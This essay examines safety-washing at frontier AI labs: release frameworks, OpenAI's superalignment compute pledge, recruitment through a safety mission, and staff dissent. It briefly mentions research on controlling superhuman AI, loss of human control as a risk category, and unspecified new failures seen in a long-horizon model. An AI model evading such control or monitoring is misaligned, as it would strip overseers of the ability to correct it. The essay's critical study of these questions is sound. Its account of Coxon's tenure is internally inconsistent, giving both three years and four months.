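# Safety-washing and the use of safety language in AI companies' deployment decisions

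## What safety-washing is and how a release decision is made

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting a company, its products or its research as safer, or more driven by safety, than the company's conduct supports. People use the word mostly about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies give safety as a reason for many of their choices, including whom they hire, when they release or hold back a model, and what they promise in writing. Substantive safety work changes what a company builds, when it releases it or how it guards it, even when the change is expensive. In safety-washing, a company uses the same language about a decision that safety did not change. A company can do both in the same week, and it can safety-wash without anyone intending to deceive.

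### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. Westerveld observed that the hotels made little other effort to cut waste, and the reused towels lowered their laundry bills. Companies were greenwashing before the term existed. By one estimate, public utilities around the first Earth Day in 1970 spent some $300 million advertising themselves as clean and green, eight times what they spent on research into reducing pollution. A common rule of thumb is still to compare what a company spends on its green image with what it spends on greener conduct.

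Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in a 2022 post, proposing the name "safetywashing" for something Scholl thought had already begun. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on its upkeep and, according to Scholl's source, many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl warned that the source, a book hostile to the company, might be misleading, though the numbers had passed a rough check. Scholl is milder than Westerveld about the hotel towel signs, granting that they probably do the environment a little good and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But Scholl suspects that hotels would probably worry less about wasted water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron would probably worry less about butterflies if environmental regulations cost less.

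Scholl's original AI example of safetywashing was a new company that planned to train transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program calls on another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, such a system would collect feedback about what people want, and people often wish that AI could act in the world more easily. Scholl guessed that the project would harm safety, but admitted knowing nothing about it beyond what was on the company's website.

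One reader replied that the term had been common among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. This is one person's recollection of informal talk, but it casts doubt on 2022 as the term's origin. Another reader had quit a well-paid job to become a trainee in AI policy at the European Parliament, and later saw the move as an attempt to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety. The reader could give only a strained explanation of how the work would make AI safer, and thought most people they had met in AI policy were making similar mistakes. This supports Scholl's point about earnest participants better than the hotel example does, because the reader was misled about their own work.

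Safety-washing is distinct from two related terms, "ethics washing" and "AI washing". Ethics washing is the accusation that a company has invented or exaggerated an interest in fair and responsible AI. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how this accusation quickly followed when technology companies began publishing principles and hiring ethics researchers. AI washing means overstating how much AI a business uses. A sustainability scholar writing in Fortune (2026) compared it with greenwashing and pointed to Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose about 600% after it vaguely announced in April 2026 that it would turn to AI. AI washing exaggerates what a product can do, whereas ethics washing and safety-washing exaggerate the care that went into it.

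### False, misleading or sincere

An accusation of safety-washing can mean that a company lied, for example by announcing that it had tested a model for some danger when it never ran the test. Documents or testimony can settle such a case, and the only difficulty is obtaining them.

More often the statements are true but give the wrong impression. Chevron's preserve exists, and the advertisements mislead by what they leave out. Fibbing was only one of the "seven sins of greenwashing" that the consultancy TerraChoice listed in 2007. Others included boasting of one green attribute while ignoring a worse problem, and making claims that are accurate but irrelevant. A lab would do the equivalent by publishing good results on a hazard it had fixed and not mentioning one it hadn't. To show this, a critic has to know what the lab left out.

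The hardest case is a sincere belief that also serves the business. An executive may sincerely think the world is safer if their company leads the field, and the same belief justifies raising more money and releasing sooner. No statement is false and nobody is hiding anything. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people who work on AI often hold genuine ethical commitments, but that their profession, role and institution shape which of those concerns reach the product and which are scaled back or postponed. If they are right, knowing that a lab's staff are sincere is little help in predicting what the lab will do. Because a sincere belief can also serve the business, tests of sincerity look for actions that go against the company's interests.

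### When policy and practice separate

Sociological research from the 1970s helps explain how honest organisations can end up safety-washing. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that organisations build elaborate formal structures of departments, policies and procedures that often fail to govern daily work. They argued that organisations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper. A firm with the expected departments looks responsible, attracts resources and survives more easily, whether or not the departments achieve anything. Safety and pollution were among their examples of public issues that lead firms to take on new programmes and professions.

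Because the adopted rules are general, following them to the letter would slow the organisation's particular work or conflict with it. The organisation could reject the rules, admit cynically that they do not fit, or promise to reform later, but each of these damages its legitimacy or its access to resources. So it keeps the rules and lets daily practice depart from them. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of stated policy from practice decoupling.

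Meyer and Rowan also describe how this looks from inside an organization. Goals become vague, and activity is measured instead of results, so hospitals count the patients they treat and neglect cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, managers leave specialists alone, and everyone assumes that others are acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argue that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running.

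Decoupling should be worst where outsiders cannot judge the output. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but the law cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. Frontier AI safety is probably more like schooling than car manufacturing in this respect, because much of it aims to prevent a catastrophe, and a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

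Ali and colleagues applied the theory to technology companies by interviewing 25 people, most of them current or former workers on responsible-AI teams. They use a distinction from later sociology between policy-practice decoupling, where staff do not follow a company's rule, and means-ends decoupling, where staff follow the rule but it does little for its purpose. They consider AI ethics a good candidate for the means-ends kind because its results are hard to measure and public scrutiny makes it embarrassing for a company to openly ignore its own policy. The interviewees described agreeable colleagues, leaders who gave them little authority, and product launches that took priority over their concerns. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The smallest firms in the sample had about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI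 or Anthropic had at the time. The study is good evidence for a mechanism, but we can learn little from it about how common that mechanism is at frontier labs.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, argues that publishing principles is harmless and that ethics washing lies in failing to turn them into regular practice. That seems right, but it doesn't cover means-ends decoupling. A lab could carry out its policy in full and still present itself as safer than it is, if the tests the policy requires measure the wrong thing.

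### How far "safety" stretches

To find a gap between safety talk and safety practice, one has to know what "safety" means. A reader of another early post on safety-washing thought the analogy with greenwashing failed here, because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader said the term could therefore be used to attack people who favour a different approach. The post's author acknowledged this danger but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare are as clear as the reader assumed.

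*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safe" has widened. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual broadening of harm-related words. The paper's baseline definition comes from safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial electronics: a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because removing all risk is usually impossible, so each industry makes a value judgement about how much to tolerate. That judgement holds only for a particular context of use. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and damage to health means death, injury or serious psychological injury such as trauma.

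Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm. In Haslam's example, "bullying" once described aggression among children and later also covered adults at work. AI safety has similarly come to include systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages people by race or gender, and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Vertical creep adds less severe harms. Safety researchers now count low mood, anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots, which the older definition would mostly have left out. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology, since a chatbot that holds intimate conversations with millions of people can cause kinds of harm that a turbine cannot.

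They decline to call the widening good or bad. They say it encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people and to specify which harms they mean. But they also say it could lead to factional quarrels and leave the word "safety" with no particular meaning. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". They add that blurring safety with other good properties can help people pass off general capability gains as safety progress.

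The broad use of "safety" also lets people make the accusation from opposite sides. Someone worried about extinction may see safety-washing when a lab files its work on offensive language under "AI safety". Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology saw it in the worry about extinction. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe argued that the labs' methods adjust a model's output and have little to do with real safety engineering, which looks for harm in the way software interacts with people and other systems. On this view, a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms, and a summit about future catastrophes lends legitimacy to companies whose present products go unchecked. Dobbe also denied that the inherent risks of complex models have anything to do with their capabilities, while OpenAI and Anthropic base their release rules on the opposite assumption.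 The disagreement about context is more useful than the one about capability because it leads to a practical demand that companies name the harm and the setting they mean. Outsiders can test a claim that a company reduced a particular harm for particular users.

The labs rarely define safety so precisely in their writing. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by searching each company's website for seven words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety" and keeping the top 25 relevant results from each. The documents discuss risks ranging from bias to bioweapons. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, and leave it unclear who is accountable after harm occurs. They describe safety as a continuing process that nobody can finish before release, and draw comparisons with nuclear power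 and aviation. As an interpretive study of texts, the paper shows how flexible the vocabulary is but cannot show whether the companies' conduct matched it.

### From training to launch

In a deployment decision, a lab chooses whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Making a model available to the lab's own staff also counts as deployment. Labs govern these decisions with safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) takes the classic form of a conditional promise not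 to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more emphasis on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a convenient guide to the order of events in a release decision, because the company wrote it to satisfy Californian and European law and had to spell out its steps. Other labs' processes differ in detail.

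**Training.** The lab trains a model on large amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Safety language at this stage is mostly statements of purpose, such as OpenAI's "We build for safety at every step", and outsiders have almost nothing to check them against.

**Dangerous-capability tests.** Next, staff and outside experts test what harm the model could help someone do, or do by itself. OpenAI concentrates on severe harm, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sorts the dangers into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The tests use stand-in tasks because nobody can test the real event. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users with better tools may later get it to do more. The phrase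 "safety testing" can mislead, because testing makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results.

**Comparison with thresholds.** A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The newer document describes three tiers for each of several dangers. A model enters the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

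Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line is less mechanical than the tiers suggest. OpenAI calls it "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This leaves room for caution, and the company reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A company in a hurry could use the same discretion to treat a model as under the threshold, and its public statement might read much the same.

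**Safeguards.** The lab then chooses protections, such as training the model to refuse, automatic filters, monitoring for misuse, or limits on who gets access, and estimates the remaining, or residual, risk. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protection. The term "acceptable" comes from safety science, and in the industries where it developed, regulators, insurers, customers and professional bodies all helped define it. For an AI model, the company that wants to launch it makes most of that judgement, within legal limits. For harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

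**The review body** is an internal group that must examine a model before release. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. A lab that mentions "rigorous internal review" in an announcement is referring to this stage, and how much the phrase should reassure readers depends on the group's power to delay a launch. There is some evidence that OpenAI's board committee has this power. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee can halt releases, and quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. Such testimony is better evidence than an organisation chart, but it is hard to judge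 what two requests show without knowing how many models the committee reviewed and how long the delays lasted.

When a lab launches a model, it usually has options between full release and no release. In a staged release, it first gives the model to a few users or offers a weaker version, then widens access later. Under iterative deployment, it releases successive models early so that developers and society can learn from real use. Labs defend both practices as safety measures, and both can also serve their commercial interests.

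A lab's own employees are often the first users of its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. By the company's account, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and this safety concern led OpenAI to pause access before any outside customer was involved. It then built new tests from what it had learned and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

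When a lab launches a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Most outsiders see nothing of the decision except the card and the announcement, and the lab writes both. A card can be accurate and still omit a test that staff ran out of time for or an objection that management overruled. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it found the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Outsiders could judge much better whether safety had affected the decision if they could compare that record with the launch date and the review body's advice.

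## Safety as a way to recruit, keep and direct staff

AI companies compete for the researchers they need at every step from training to launch, and many of these researchers care whether their employer takes the dangers of AI seriously. A lab therefore has reason to talk about safety to its own staff as well as to the public. Staff give up more than the public does when they believe what the lab tells them, but they are also harder to mislead, because some of them see the budgets and attend the meetings.

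### What a safety mission buys

The best-documented example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the article, Marantz said that the scientists most able to build advanced AI were among those most frightened of it. By many people's account, Altman recruited them by saying he was just as scared. Farrow added that OpenAI might not be able to match Google's pay but could offer people the chance to be "the good guys". Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

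The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the article at length, including its report that programmers took significant pay cuts to work at OpenAI and that Altman told early recruits it would stay a pure nonprofit. Such a pay cut is in effect a donation made because of what the organisation promises to do, and the recruit usually can't get the money back if the promise isn't kept.

Altman described the pitch differently in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025). Asked how OpenAI hired top researchers for less money than its competitors offered, he answered that "the pitch was just come build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Altman said that openly aiming to build it was heretical at the time, so the pitch put off almost everyone except original thinkers. The two accounts are compatible, since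 a researcher can want to build AGI and also want someone careful to be in charge of it. But ambition alone doesn't explain why recruits would need an assurance about nonprofit status, so the moral half of the pitch probably also helped attract them.

Much of what outsiders know about safety promises inside OpenAI comes from the New Yorker article, so its methods matter. Its reporters, Farrow and Marantz, spoke to more than a hundred people and obtained internal documents. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) praised the sourcing and credited Altman with giving the reporters numerous interviews. thezvi found the article mostly fair, but thought some of it used a style of journalism that makes things look suspicious. The reporters say they found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes. Their case therefore depends on which episodes people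 chose to write down and pass on. The article is safer to use as a source on particular events, together with the replies it prints, than as a verdict on Altman's character.

The labs could recruit from people who were already worried about AI. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces much of that worry to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and counts rogue AI among its priorities. Funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Its online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the major labs, especially labs they thought needed more watchdogs, so a lab could gain some safety researchers by seeming careless as well as by seeming careful. By Hao's account, the newcomers enlarged Anthropic and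 replenished the safety-minded group at OpenAI.

### A reason for effort and for secrecy

Once people have joined for a mission, managers can appeal to it. They can ask someone to work on a product because its revenue will pay for safe AGI, or to keep a result quiet because a less careful rival might use it. The employee may well agree without having to be ordered. Hao told Big Think that Altman aligns staff to an unusual degree by cultivating a "quasi-religious sense of purpose", which convinces them that the ends justify the means. The Nation (2025), reviewing Hao's book, highlights two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence.

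The instructions that follow from such a mission can change greatly while the mission stays the same. *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, by the technical writer Tom Johnson on I'd Rather Be Writing, reproduces Hao's list of what OpenAI's mission has meant. In 2015 it meant being a nonprofit and publishing research openly. In 2016 Sutskever wrote to colleagues that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". By 2020 the mission meant selling access to a model whose workings the company kept private, and by 2024 it meant offering people capable tools free or at a good price.

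Hao concludes that the mission is useful to leaders because it is vague. A more charitable reading of the list is that OpenAI changed its methods but kept its goal. Someone who comes to think a technology is dangerous, for example, has a good reason to stop publishing instructions for it. This reading gets harder to sustain as the list goes on, because so many of the revisions also helped OpenAI raise money or compete.

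*Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a forum post, quotes Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI, which was based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. Hao found that competitiveness and pressure for funding had worn away the company's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation.

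OpenAI used legal agreements as well as shared belief to keep people quiet. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to disparage the company. OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it, or even if they acknowledged that the non-disparagement clause existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never enforced it and was rewriting the paperwork. Because of these terms, it is unclear whether former employees who said nothing critical before 2024 were content or were protecting their equity.

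### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such a system could lead to human extinction, and admitted that it had no way to steer one. It aimed to solve the core technical problem within four years by building an automated researcher roughly as able as a human one, then running it on vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to do the rest of the work. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of that share at more than a billion dollars.

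The announcement was also a job advertisement. Its first paragraph paired the compute pledge with an appeal for researchers and engineers, and its last section was addressed to people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment: "this is your time to make the switch". Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, signed it. They had good reason to want the pledge kept, since their own research would depend on the compute.

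By May 2024 both had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its chips came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

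Two years later, in the New Yorker article, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

The 1–2% and 20% figures can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. The pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, so it shrank as a share of the whole each time OpenAI bought more chips. No one gave the team a clear way to calculate it, either. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year and OpenAI's total compute then tripled (a hypothetical increase),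 the team would have been due about 1.7% of the new total, which is within the range the four people reported. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem as a whole and said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it might have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

These readings make the pledge weaker than it sounded, but they are not a very good defence of how OpenAI treated it. If executives had read the pledge in one of these ways, Murati could have told Leike that the team was getting the compute it had been promised. Instead, she reportedly said that nobody could have delivered what the team had been promised. OpenAI may have meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but it closed the team before the end of the first.

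Leike told the reporters that the superalignment effort "was a pretty effective retention tool". He spoke on the record and was the person best placed to see the effect on the team, but his statement doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI made the pledge for that purpose. Leaders may have meant it and later wanted the chips for something else. The timing of the problems would help settle this. Five of Kahn's sources said they got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, the pledge was probably unrealistic when OpenAI published it, which also fits Murati's remark.

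OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. It did not respond when Kahn asked for comment in 2024. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's public complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". They thanked Leike and argued for testing the models then under development more closely and giving less weight to theoretical approaches to future ones. A company can reasonably change its research strategy, and this explains why OpenAI might close the team, but it does little to explain why requests were refused while the team still existed. OpenAI has since announced a $7.5 million grant for an independent alignment fund, which is under 1% of the value Farrow and Marantz put on the original pledge. According to Tech Brew, when the two reporters asked to speak to researchers working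 on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is consistent on the main point. Fortune's half-dozen sources and The New Yorker's four agree with one another and with Leike, who said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Some of these sources may be the same people, since they were describing a team of about 25. Fortune's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. That is an understandable reason, but it stops readers from checking what each of them could see. The 1–2% figure is less certain, and OpenAI has not published the quarterly allocations that would settle it. Even so, the pledge looks like safety-washing as defined earlier, because OpenAI used it to recruit staff while presenting itself as more committed to this research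 than its later decisions supported.

### When staff push back

Employees who join a company for its mission can also threaten to leave over it. According to the New Yorker article, OpenAI executives in the company's early years discussed a fundraising scheme that became known internally as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the policy director, said Brockman's aim was to set up a prisoner's dilemma among governments, a situation in which each party does what is safest for itself and all of them end up worse off. Each country would pay OpenAI for fear of what would happen if only its rivals did. Page Hedley, who worked on policy at the company, summed up the premise as the question of what would happen if OpenAI sold the most destructive technology ever invented to Vladimir Putin.

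Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, but the company dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman has said he wasn't serious, and OpenAI told the reporters it was one of many ideas it had considered. Marantz told WNYC Studios that one defence was that the company had talked about giving the technology to governments, not selling it.

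Farrow and Marantz cite documents from the time and several participants, which makes it hard to believe that the plan was only a joke. The evidence that it ended because of the threats to quit is weaker, since this is inferred from the order of events and from Hedley's reading of Altman. If the inference is right, the researchers' scarcity gave them a power that no safety framework had yet given anyone. Staff could also use their position in smaller ways, as when an employee told a board member that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the required safety review.

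Employees have also used this power in the opposite direction. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, partly over whether he could be trusted with a dangerous technology, OpenAI's staff rebelled and he was back within days. A company's employees are therefore an unreliable check on its leaders. They may disagree with one another about safety, or care about it and still trust the chief executive. By 2023, many of OpenAI's staff presumably also had a lot of equity at stake.

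Some staff who bargain over safety eventually leave. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating its 2019 investment from Microsoft. His first demand was to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. The clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and help it if that project came closer to building AGI safely. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would make the promise largely empty. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Relations got worse, and in 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left to found Anthropic.

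Much of this story comes from more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. Because he wrote them at the time, they are better evidence than recollection of what he believed and when, and they show that Anthropic did not invent the safety dispute later for its marketing. They are still one side's record, and Amodei now runs a direct competitor, where Clark and Leike also went to work. Sutskever's memos to the board, which include some seventy pages of Slack messages and other material, have a similar weakness because he chose the messages to make a case. The contract itself would be better evidence about the Microsoft provision than either man's memory.

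### Belief or manipulation?

Hao's book divides the people inside OpenAI into two camps, which others have nicknamed Doomers and Boomers. Doomers think AI could kill everyone and want to slow it down or restrict its release. Boomers think progress is good and faster progress is better. Some colleagues saw Altman as trying to represent both sides. According to *Gods and Demons*, the Doomers' grievance ran so deep because several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many Doomers came to feel that the company had used their work for the opposite of its original purpose.

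Critics say the book treats the mission as a trick. In a review, Johnson calls it a tremendous piece of reporting but suspects that Hao doesn't take AGI seriously, which makes AGI look like a far-fetched story Altman tells to get his way and makes the struggles inside the company look one-sided. An anonymous reviewer on the site PrometheusRoot accuses Hao of treating the mission as "pure manipulation". Hao gave the critics some grounds when she told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that the pursuit of AGI is "a faith-based idea", a position that the progress of AI since then has made harder to defend.

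The criticism misdescribes what Hao says about employees, though. She told Big Think that she had at first taken the talk of doom for only rhetoric, but changed her mind while reporting, after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families. In the book, she allows that the mission may have begun in sincere idealism. She says it is very hard to tell whether Altman believes in these dangers or just finds the belief useful. She is harsher about the founders, who in her view wanted to dominate AI themselves in place of Google and found a good story about why that was right. The critics' complaint is fairest on this point, because she is inferring motives from results.

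This dispute matters less to recruitment than either side suggests. A mission attracts and keeps people best when they believe in it, whether or not their leader does. A company can also make use of a danger that is real. If the Doomers are right about the risk, breaking a promise of resources to study it is worse than it would be on Hao's view.

Hao interviewed more than 260 people for the book, but OpenAI withdrew an invitation to speak to employees at its headquarters, so the book includes less of the leadership's response than the New Yorker article does. After publication, Hao acknowledged that a unit error had led the book to overstate a Chilean data centre's water use by a factor of a thousand. The error was in a chapter on another subject and has little bearing on what staff told her about their colleagues, but it is a reason to check the book's figures before repeating them.

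### Anthropic's version of the pitch

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and the company has recruited on that reputation ever since. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly challenged it. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X, accusing both of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the posts' overnight audience at more than 100 million.

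Coxon complained that the safety work at the two companies was no match for the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be deciding alone to develop such systems. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

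Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested, which is good evidence that Coxon was sincere but not that the claims were accurate, since people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. Four months is also a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, and someone working on pretraining may see more of how fast models improve than of how managers weigh a release. The same limits apply to the reassuring part of the testimony. Coxon's report of seeing no corners cut is some evidence that none were, particularly since Coxon had no motive to flatter the company, but others may have seen them cut. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which might count as a motive for attacking Anthropic if the posts had not attacked OpenAI just as hard.

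Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, its research into making models do what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. It had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and Dario Amodei has called for the most advanced AI development to slow down.

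Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. That motive could explain the 10%, but it doesn't explain well why a head of alignment would announce that the company had no plan as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The reply is decent evidence that senior staff at Anthropic are seriously worried and can say so without leaving. It is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic acts on that worry. In 2023, OpenAI made nearly the same admission, that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence, in an announcement inviting people to apply for jobs.

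Coxon and Hubinger describe a problem closer to the means-ends decoupling that Ali and colleagues wrote about, in which people do the prescribed work in good faith and it isn't enough. Neither account includes a specific broken promise to researchers like the compute pledge. Coxon also gave a reason why good faith might not restrain the company. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead. OpenAI's employees could threaten to quit over the countries plan because they thought the world would be safer without it, but employees can't make that threat if they think resigning would hand the lead to someone more reckless.

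## Safety arguments for building and releasing sooner

The fear that a more reckless company would take the lead keeps worried researchers in their jobs and gives their employers a safety reason to build quickly. Companies have also argued that releasing models early teaches them, through real use, how to make the models safe (iterative deployment), and that waiting to build would let chips pile up and make a later jump in AI more sudden (the compute-overhang argument). Any of these arguments could be right, but they all support what a company would want to do anyway for money. To judge whether an argument affects a company's decisions, it helps to ask what the company would do differently if it stopped believing the argument.

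### Learning from early releases

Iterative deployment depends on several assumptions. AI has to improve gradually enough that the faults of one model help predict the faults of the next. Users have to find problems that testers miss, and any harm in the meantime has to be small enough to repair. The developer has to act on what it learned before it releases a stronger model.

Using a model reveals problems that tests miss, as happened with OpenAI's model for long-running tasks. But OpenAI's own staff found those problems before any outside customer was involved, so a company can get some of the benefit without a public release.

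The best-known dispute about early release concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was weak by today's standards. It could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs, but longer passages often turned into non sequiturs or gibberish. OpenAI nevertheless withheld the full model and its source code, citing the risk of malicious use, and gave selected news outlets limited access to a demo. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought its claims about misuse were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt to make an unreleased model sound powerful. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI published a small version at the start, larger ones in May and August, and the full model that November.

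It is hard to tell from these events whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. Showing the model to journalists while withholding it from researchers helped make headlines, but a company interested only in publicity had little reason to spend the next nine months releasing it in steps. The delay also cost OpenAI little revenue, because it had no product to sell at the time, so it is weak evidence of how much the company would give up for safety.

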